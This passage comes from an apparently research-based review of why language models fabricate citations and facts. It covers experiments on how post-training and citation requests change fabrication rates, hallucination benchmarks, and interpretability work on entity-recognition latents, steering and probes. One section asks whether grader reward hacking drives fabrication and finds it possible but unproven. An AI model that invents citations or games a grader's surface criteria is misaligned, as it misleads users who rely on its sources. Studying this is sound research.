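The results did not support Naboulsi's prediction that the rise would be steepest for obscure questions, where a model is unlikely to know the answer but would still earn a reward for a convincing one. With each stage, the odds of fabrication grew only 1.09 times as fast for obscure questions as for known ones, and the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, which raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93.

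Obscurity could still affect fabrication despite this result. The test compares how fast the odds grow, so it could find no difference even if one category had a much higher rate throughout. For example, if post-training multiplied the odds by ten in both categories, a rate of 2% would become 17% and a rate of 10% would become 53%. Each question is also categorized by the work it asks about, but the outcome depends on every citation in the response. A model can identify a famous paper correctly and then add an invented one in support, which would count as a fabrication on a question about a known work.

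#### Asking for citations

The second experiment changed only the prompt, so the model's knowledge stayed the same. One prompt was just the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. A third didn't mention sources but asked for an answer about as long as the citation prompt would produce.

| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9% | 34% |
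| Longer answer | – | 45% |
| At least two citations | 1% | 74% |

Asking for citations more than doubled the fabrication rate in post-trained models, and length explains only part of the increase. The three original base models fabricated less when asked for citations, mostly because they stopped citing. That decrease doesn't apply to all base models, since the rate in a fourth, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48% to 72%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

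Some of the rise occurs because a response with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fabricated, 40% of responses with one citation would contain a fabrication, compared with 64% of responses with two. With all 15 models included, holding the number of citations fixed cut the odds ratio for the difference between post-trained and base models from 6.8 to 2.3. That adjustment can't cleanly separate the two effects, because asking for citations increases their number.

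A fourth version of the prompt told models that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation. Across all 12 original models, the share of responses with any citation fell from 68% to 32%, even though the gaps in the models' knowledge were the same.

#### Reward hacking or following instructions

Another experiment tested whether a careless grader would favor the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring program on four surface features of citations: their number, correct formatting, and the plausibility of their authors and of their venues. The program had no information about whether the cited works existed. On a family of models it had not seen, it scored the post-trained response above the base model's 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, so the program was rewarding quantity.

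This shows that a grader who counts sources would favour fabrication, but not that the rewards used to train these models did. Half of the program's training examples were responses from base models and half were from post-trained models, so it seems to have learned to tell the two apart, which is different from learning what human raters prefer.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because instruction-following alone would explain the same results. A post-trained model does what the user asks. If the user asks for two citations and the model has learned none, it can comply only by inventing them, even if training never rewarded fake sources.

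The timing fits this simpler explanation better. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a grader's reward. The odds of fabrication were 10 times the base level at that stage and 17 times after preference optimisation, with no further increase in the final models. Kang and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess, and example answers full of unfamiliar references could have that effect. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model twice with different rewards. Naboulsi also tested whether fabricated citations can be detected from hidden states, which a later section covers.

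The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. An AI judge decided which citations were fabricated. In a sample that Naboulsi alone checked by hand, the judge caught 78% of the fabrications, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged were real. The finding that post-trained models fabricated citations in 74% of responses when asked for them also depends on a correction for citations that the databases had wrongly confirmed. Under the procedure as first registered, without that correction, the rate was 57%.

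### How often current models guess

None of the models in those experiments is at the frontier. For current models, the most useful figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. The October 2026 version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models answer without tools, and another model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

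Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The benchmark separately scores accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, ranked second in accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

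The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either answers wrongly or declines. It is easily misread as the share of all answers that are false. A model that gets 90% of the questions right, gets 9% wrong and declines 1% has a hallucination rate of 90%. Another that gets 10% right, gets 18% wrong and declines 72% has a rate of 20%, although it gives twice as many false answers. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, although it is a very small model that can't have known most of the answers.

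A fairer comparison uses two models that both answer many questions correctly. The benchmark's net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can work out figures that the page doesn't list. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59% right and 5% wrong. Claude gave somewhat more correct answers but more than four times as many false ones. A difference in knowledge can't explain that, so it must come largely from how readily each model answers when it is unsure.

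That readiness can change quickly between models from one developer. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the benchmark, with no loss of accuracy. These figures are not directly comparable with the October ones, because that month's revision removed questions that had become too easy.

AA-Omniscience doesn't report how common each fact is in training data, so it can't show whether models guess more about rare facts than about common ones they didn't learn. It also tests models on one question at a time. A model that declines to answer a single question may still invent three references to complete a list of ten when it knows only seven, and Naboulsi's results give some reason to expect this.

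## Interventions: known-entity and unknown-entity features

Whether a language model answers or declines a question may depend on whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a recognition signal inside language models, then altered it to see whether the models' behaviour changed. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They repeated parts of the work on the larger Gemma 2 9B and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

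### Finding the latents

Researchers took nearly 35,000 entities from the Wikidata database and had the model complete sentences about them, such as one that names a film and stops before the director's name.

| Type | Entities | Facts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
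| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the entities in between. They accept that some labels are wrong, because a model can correctly guess facts about an entity it doesn't know.

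These labels apply to whole entities, so a film counts as known if the model gets its director and genre right, even if it gets the other four facts wrong. The discarded entities, for which the model got only one fact right, are also a likely source of fabrications.

For each entity, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the name and used existing sparse autoencoders to split it into latents. They gave every latent a separation score:

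separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A latent that is active on 70% of known films and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 for films. To find a latent that works for all four types, they chose the one whose lowest score across the types was highest, excluding any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens. They found an unknown-entity latent the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

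The best scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The known-entity latent is active on names such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". A small change to a famous name can therefore switch which latent is active.

As a check, Ferrando and colleagues tried 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended:

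| Model | Known-entity latent active | Unknown-entity latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The differences are in the expected direction, but the unknown-entity latent missed nearly half of the new songs in both Gemma models. Some of the song titles may have appeared in the training data in another context. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) later measured how well the two latents separate 800 held-out entities in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and reported an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent.

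The last token of a famous name is easy to predict from the tokens before it, so a "known entity" latent might be responding to predictable text rather than recognition. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a latent's activity and the probability of the token, which they call negligible. But the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how large the correlation can be. If the latent were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 at that frequency would mean the tokens that activate it are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability may therefore explain part of that latent's behaviour, although the same calculation gives almost no difference for Llama's known-entity latent.

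### Steering, weight editing and attention

To test whether the latents affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of the model, whose developers had trained it to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the refusals. Then they asked again while adding a latent's direction *d* to the hidden state, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

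new state = old state + α*d*

Adding the unknown-entity direction brought refusals close to 100% for all four types of entity. It also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals slightly, and in one example led the model to make up details about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers had found both latents in the base model, before any chat training, and infer that chat training uses a recognition signal that pretraining had already produced.

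The effects were weaker in the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already refused most questions about unknown entities, so questions about known entities were a clearer test. Adding the unknown-entity direction increased its refusals, but adding the known-entity direction did not reduce them.

In Gemma 2 2B, α was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the hidden state. Suppose the original state has length 1 and the added vector has length 2 and is roughly perpendicular to it. The new state then has length of about √5, or 2.2. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the intervention partly overwrites the original state, whose contents reach the next layer at about 45% of their usual strength.

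Some replies got worse at higher steering strengths. Asked where Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At α = 200 it said that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, still within the range used in the experiment, it called him a professional soccer player, although all the players in the data set play basketball. From 700 upward, many replies began with stray characters.

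The measured effect also depends on how refusals are counted. Ferrando and colleagues searched the replies for stock phrases. When Che and Li repeated the steering at α = 400 on 400 questions, the same phrase search classified 92% of the replies as refusals. A language model that classified replies by whether they gave a substantive answer counted 79% as refusals, up from 33% without steering. Steering does increase refusals, but some replies contain a refusal phrase and then answer anyway.

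Ferrando and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention. Instead of adding the unknown-entity direction, they prevented the model from ever producing it. They replaced each weight matrix *W* that writes to the hidden state with

*W* − *Wd*ᵀ*d*

which removes the part of its output that points along *d*. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model relies on the direction, because it doesn't push the hidden state to an extreme value. It is also a blunt edit, though, since it removes the direction from every layer and every token, along with anything else the model uses it for. The comparison with random latents covered steering only.

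Another experiment connects the latents to the recall process described in the background section, in which attention heads extract a fact from the enriched entity. In Gemma 2 2B, these heads attend more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced attention to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased attention to an unknown one. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues compared each latent with ten random ones. The unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, it significantly outperformed only one of the ten, though the second-best latent worked better.

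These attention tests used α = 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. For Gemma 2 2B, this is much weaker steering than in the refusal test. Based on Che and Li's measurements, steering at this strength would raise a typical entity's unknown-entity latent to about the highest value that occurs without steering. The attention effect may therefore be closer to what happens in normal use than the refusals are.

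*Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, also independently found directions linked to made-up facts about unknown entities, and showed that steering with them could change a model's behaviour.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that was current then but is far behind today's. They built a replacement for its MLP layers out of 30 million *features*, which play the same role as latents. For a given prompt, they graphed which features raise or lower the activity of others. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the real model.

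One of Anthropic's prompts asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model has no information about anyone by that name. Given the sentence as plain text to complete, the model wrote "pickleball". Asked the question in chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features gets its main input from features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant. Anthropic describes refusal as Claude's default behaviour. A second group of features, for unfamiliar names, also promotes refusal, and these features too seem to switch on by default when a name appears.

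The model can answer questions about Michael Jordan because features tied to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features that are active by default. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

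Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, though the graph suggests it should push the model toward refusing. Most interventions needed strengths well above the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

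#### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

If recognising a name turns off a default refusal, the model may answer any question about a familiar entity, even when it lacks the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found a case of this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the most famous papers in deep learning, but Karpathy is not one of its authors. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, the model responded that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

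For Batson, the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features were active and the known-answer features were not. For Karpathy, several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they prevented a refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined.

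The model had a general association between Karpathy and deep learning, and it supplied a title that training text links to that field. Invented references similarly tend to credit prominent authors. The label "known answer" is misleading here, because these features were active even though the model didn't give a correct answer. At least in this case, they tracked entity familiarity more than factual reliability.

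The same mechanism could produce a false DOI for Watson and Crick's paper. It also gives a reason to expect that a model allowed to abstain will fabricate most often about moderately familiar works. This is still only a prediction, because the evidence comes from a detailed study of one fabricated answer in one model. Nobody has yet shown how many invented citations arise this way.

### Why models answer despite the signal

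Failure to recognize unknown entities can't explain every failure to decline. Gemma 2 2B answered about two thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, although its hidden states usually distinguish those entities from known ones. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for another explanation in the moment before a model writes its first word.

At that point the model has given every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*, which it then converts into a probability. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens with which models typically begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. They define the commit-abstain margin as

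Δ = highest logit among answer tokens − highest logit among abstention tokens

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no answer, so the leading answer token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the leading abstention token. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

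Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, ranging from 0.64 to 0.91 depending on the model and the benchmark. It was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

#### Early commitment and late correction

A hidden state is a sum of updates, so the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from each attention head and MLP layer. To find which contributions matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every component. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open all the gates and once with pressure to close them. They classed a component as promoting commitment if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and as promoting abstention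 if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. They call these components the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up a median of 5% of a model's components.

The components that promote commitment are mostly in earlier layers. The running total moved toward an answer through the first 80% of the layers, both when the model wrongly answered and when it rightly abstained. It then dropped steeply in the runs that ended in abstention. In the other runs, it kept rising for a while and fell too late to change the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models carry a signal that the question is unanswerable, but that it appears late and is too weak to overturn the commitment already built up.

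Amplifying the components gives a way to test this. If the abstention signal is merely too weak, making it stronger should fix the errors. On held-out questions, moderate amplification (up to three times) had these effects:

| Components amplified | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that promote abstention | 19.7% | 41.5% |
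| Those that promote commitment | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstention signal reduced wrong answers to questions the models didn't know by about ten percentage points, but increased refusals of questions they could have answered by about the same amount. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would rise from 69.2% to 69.4%. The models already declined about a third of the questions they could have answered, so part of the problem is that the signal is too imprecise, at least once the model has summed the separate contributions into a single margin. Those contributions hold more information than their sum, and the section on trials of abstention describes a policy that uses it.

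Removing the components that promote abstention made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing those that promote commitment also made them answer more often, and it lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average. The commitment components seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart, so comparing the two sets of components to an accelerator and a weak brake is too simple.

None of the benchmarks in the main analysis tests rare facts. One contains questions with no definitive answer, another pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer, and the third asks multi-step questions after removing a document the model needs. In the last two, the model can in principle notice that something is missing from the text it was given. By contrast, a request for an obscure paper's DOI has a definite answer, and the prompt gives no sign that the model lacks it. Nguyen and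 colleagues state that their account doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, and most invented specifics are errors of this kind.

### When the detecting direction doesn't steer

Another explanation is that a model represents its unfamiliarity with an entity in a form that has little effect on what it writes. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

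The perfect score is partly due to easy examples. Many of the invented names look invented, and a simple property of the name's input vector, before the first layer, separated them from real names with 83% accuracy. The test also covers only whether an entity exists, not whether the model knows a given fact about a real one.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to turn detection into refusal, with mixed results:

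- Adding the difference between the average hidden states for invented and real entities made the model refuse less often.
- Amplifying a sparse autoencoder latent for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not change how often it refused.
- Adding a direction built from the vocabulary, which favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

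The first two results support the paper's title. The third complicates it, because Galeone and colleagues count that vocabulary direction as a detector too, and it did steer the model. The latent's failure doesn't contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who steered the same model with a different latent from an earlier layer.

To explain the gap, Galeone and colleagues compare the vocabulary direction for detection with a similar one for refusal. The cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. They take this small but consistent value as a sign that detecting and acting are separate, but it may instead come from their word lists. Each direction is the average vector for one list of words minus the average for another, and the lists for the two directions share the words "I", "The" and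 "It". If the words' vectors were otherwise unrelated and equally long, that overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11.

They also found that the angle between the directions doesn't predict behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B's directions were also nearly perpendicular, but it refused every question about an invented entity, so the information must reach its output by some other route. They conclude that a developer can't tell from the cosine whether steering will work.

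Rotating the detection direction by 15 degrees toward the refusal direction produced the best results on a harder set of questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for questions about obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for questions about plausible ones, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. However, the rotation itself may not have caused the improvement. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18, and the researchers don't report the unrotated direction's score on the harder set.

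### What steering shows about normal operation

Steering shows that a model's behaviour is sensitive to a direction, but not that the model uses that direction without intervention, because a large intervention can set off computations that ordinary inputs never trigger. Che and Li directly tested whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B ordinarily uses the two latents from Ferrando and colleagues.

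They began with the size of the push. On ordinary questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of about 5 and never exceeded 32. The published steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li set the latent to chosen values at the last token of the name and counted abstentions on 400 new questions:

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
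| 15.5 (high, but within the natural range) | 38.5% |
| 118 (the level that steering reaches) | 49.0% |

Setting the latent to a value it naturally exceeds on only about one question in twenty changed almost nothing. Even the extreme value raised abstention by only 12 points, compared with 46 points for the full steering procedure. Both interventions give the latent the same value at the name, so most of the steering effect probably comes from the tokens after the name, where the full procedure also adds the direction.

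Their next test swaps the latent's natural values between questions. They matched 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. *Installing* means copying the latent's value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity question, to see how much of that difference appears. *Removing* means copying the known-entity value into the unknown-entity question, to see how much of the difference disappears. They ran the same test using the overall direction between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities, and repeated this second test on 400 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

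| Signal | Share of the difference that installing creates | Share that removing eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, average direction | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama, average direction | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the four effects for the two latents is statistically distinguishable from zero, so a single latent carries little of the information that normally makes this model abstain. The average directions carry more. In Llama, installing the unfamiliar value almost reproduces the usual abstention, but removing it has little effect, perhaps because other tokens and layers carry the same information. In Gemma, removing the value has a much larger effect than installing it, so the direction contributes to abstention but is not enough to produce it alone.

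These results limit the claims of Ferrando and colleagues but don't overturn them, because Che and Li edited a single token, whereas the weight-editing test removed the direction everywhere. For another direction, which controls whether the model obeys an instruction to refuse, setting it to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing it from all layers and tokens lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity direction could likewise matter across all layers and tokens even though its value at the name has little effect. Che and Li's method can detect effects at natural values, since installing a natural value of the refusal direction raised refusals by 29 points.

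Che and Li also separated recognizing an entity from knowing facts about it. They used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F for a video game. Using the common name in a question raised the known-entity latent and made the model's answers about 11 points more accurate. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none. The latent rises when the model has access to more facts, but raising it doesn't give the model that access.

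That limits what a developer could do with these latents, since a fixed push toward refusal also affects questions the model would have answered correctly, as it did with the well-known basketball player. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found the same kind of entity latent in Qwen3.6-27B, which is more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The latent had an AUROC of 0.81 and a plain linear probe scored 0.89, a difference within the margin of error. According to Che and Li's summary of the rest of that work, steering with the single latent did not improve the calibration of the model's answers, and removing several such features at once made it hallucinate more.

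## Probes: familiarity and fabrication in hidden states

A probe could help both before and during an answer. Before the model answers, a probe can read the hidden state at the name or at the end of the question and predict whether the model knows the answer. This can trigger a search or a refusal, but it is a single prediction for the whole question. While the model writes, a probe can score each token and flag a name, date or citation that is probably fabricated. It can pick out one false page number in an otherwise correct reference, though only after the model has started to write it.

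### Predicting whether the model knows

According to Brzezinka's *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva trained probes on the hidden states of entity names. Ferrando and colleagues write that the probes' performance correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about those entities.

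Brzezinka measured recognition and correctness on the same entities, using Bielik, a family of Polish language models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. For each of four entity types (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the test has 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that sound Polish. Each prompt asks for one sentence saying who or what the entity is.

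Brzezinka took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, several tokens after the name. This is more cautious than using the state at the name itself, which an unusual string of letters can disturb whether or not the model knows the person. A linear probe separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00 for every model and entity type.

The study also tried two measures that need no trained probe. The idea behind them is that recalling a stored fact should concentrate activity in a few MLP neurons, while making something up should spread it over many. If *aᵢ* is the activation of neuron *i*, its share of the activity is

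*pᵢ* = *aᵢ*² / Σⱼ *aⱼ*²

One measure sums the squares of each neuron's share of the activity, and the inverse of that sum is the effective number of active neurons. Four equally active neurons each have a share of 0.25, so the sum is 0.25 and the effective number is 4. If one neuron has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.06. The other measure is the entropy of the shares, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, which rises as activity spreads. The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00.

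These scores depend on labels more than the method suggests. Brzezinka used labels to pick the best layer and the better measure for each model, and replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so the scores don't show which group had the more concentrated activity. When Brzezinka shuffled the athletes' labels and repeated the selection, 5% of the trials scored above roughly 0.71, so that is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The signal is still clearly real, since the average AUROC was 0.93–0.97 when the layer and measure were chosen on half of the athletes and tested on the other half.

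#### Name length, invented strings and wording

Invented names might differ from famous ones in ways unrelated to a model's knowledge, such as length. Token count alone separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 for the two smaller models and 0.61 for the two larger ones, which split words differently. For writers and musicians, token count was no better than guessing, but the probe did as well on them as on athletes, so length can't explain its success.

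Invented names may also contain unusual letter sequences, so Brzezinka compared famous athletes with obscure real ones. The activity measures still scored 0.97–1.00, which rules out unusual letter sequences as the main explanation.

Comparing obscure real athletes with invented ones gave a less clear result. The models know almost nothing about either group, so a signal that tracked only familiarity should score near the baseline. The activity measures scored 0.70–0.82 and the linear probe 0.82–0.91. Some of the difference may come from odd strings in the names, and some from slight familiarity with the real ones.

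The probes were also sensitive to wording, so a probe trained on one form of question may not work on another. Probes trained on one type of entity and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.92–0.99, depending on the model, but individual scores fell as low as 0.64 when cities were involved. The prompts asked "what is" about a city and "who is" about a person. With the neutral question "What do you know about…?", a probe trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities, but one trained on cities scored only 0.82–0.98 on writers.

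#### Recognised athletes and invented achievements

Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete from each model to see how recognition relates to correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the answers about the famous athletes twice, once strictly and once allowing omissions and cut-off sentences.

| Bielik model | Probe's AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Famous athletes with five correct answers, strict grading | Same, lenient grading |
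|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The probe detected almost perfectly which athletes the smallest model recognised, but that model didn't answer all five questions correctly for any of them. It often identified the person correctly and then invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

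The two scales exaggerate the contrast. Telling famous names from invented ones is so easy that the larger models had no room to improve, while getting all five answers right is hard. If each answer independently had an 85% chance of being right, all five would be right only 44% of the time, which is about the largest model's rate. Still, the smallest model failed on most of the athletes even under lenient grading.

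Brzezinka also checked whether any internal measure separated the famous athletes that a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The results were erratic. For the largest model under lenient grading, the linear probe scored 0.93, but only nine athletes were in the incorrect group. For the smallest model, in the split with the most even groups, the probe scored 0.58, lower than the 0.68 it reached in a trial with shuffled labels. Forty-two athletes are too few to rule out a signal of factual reliability, but the results give no good evidence of one.

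The study compared these measures with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. A program groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Five answers with the same meaning give 0, and five with different meanings give ln 5, or about 1.6. Semantic entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of only 0.71–0.83. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78–0.87 in the three larger models, and Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where the activity measures fail.

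That comparison favours semantic entropy, because it was tested on all 126 athletes, while the activity measures were tested on only the 42 famous ones. Two thirds of the 126 are obscure or invented, so a detector can score well just by recognising famous names. Suppose the largest model was wrong about all 84 of those and about 23 of the famous athletes, and right about the other 19. A detector that perfectly recognised famous names but had no information about facts would correctly rank every pair of right and wrong answers involving the 84, and half of the pairs involving the 23. Its AUROC would be (84 + 11.5)/107, or 0.89, which is higher than semantic entropy's 0.87.

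Recognition had almost no effect on whether the Bielik models declined. In Brzezinka's audit, they gave 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist, and only two were refusals and one was hedged. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals, but with the same prompts, Google's Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. The most likely reason for the difference is the training that turned each model into an assistant. Many of Gemma's answers about famous athletes were still imperfect. Under strict grading, it was right all five times for only 7 of them.

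#### A latent for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of wrong answers as well as one of unfamiliar names. They asked the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model about films, cities and songs, and discarded the refusals. They then compared sparse autoencoder latents just before the model gave right and wrong answers, and chose the latent with the most consistent difference across the three entity types. On new questions, that latent separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

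In ordinary text, this latent activates on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation, which suggests that it represents something like "unknown". But many of the wrong answers are probably about entities the model didn't recognise, so part of the 0.73 may come from entity familiarity. Testing the latent only on entities the model clearly recognises would show how much it adds beyond familiarity.

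### Citation counts in hidden states

The Bielik test compares extremes, but most real questions fall between them. Zhong and colleagues looked for a graded signal by probing two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, on the 9,108 papers from their authorship test. They fitted a linear formula to predict the logarithm of each paper's citation count from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any names.

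They measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain. On papers held out from the fitting, *R*² was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.59 for Mistral. Predictions from only the title's words and a standard numerical summary of its meaning reached 0.13, and predictions from field, year, number of authors and title length reached 0.04. After the researchers removed everything the title-based predictions could explain, the hidden states still explained about half of the variation. With shuffled citation counts, they explained none.

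Zhong and colleagues interpret this as familiarity with particular papers. That is plausible, but the title-based program is a weak control because it learned from only a few thousand titles. A model with 32 billion parameters was trained on enough text to infer from a title that a paper introduced a popular method or reviewed an active field, so it could predict a high citation count for a paper that wasn't in its training data. Papers published after the models' training data ended would be a better test, because success on those couldn't come from recognition.

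The sample also makes the probe's task easier because it includes about as many papers with 1,000 citations as with 5, so citation counts vary much more than in a random sample. The probe separated the most cited quarter of papers from the least cited quarter with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but its AUROC was only 0.83 when separating papers with no citations from all others.

Author lists tended to have fewer errors when the predicted count was higher, but a high prediction did not make a list reliable. For Qwen, the average error was 0.99 in the tenth of papers with the lowest predictions and 0.84 in the tenth with the highest, which had about 2,400 citations on average. If the model answered only about papers in the top tenth, its lists would still be mostly wrong.

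#### Does the signal affect the answer?

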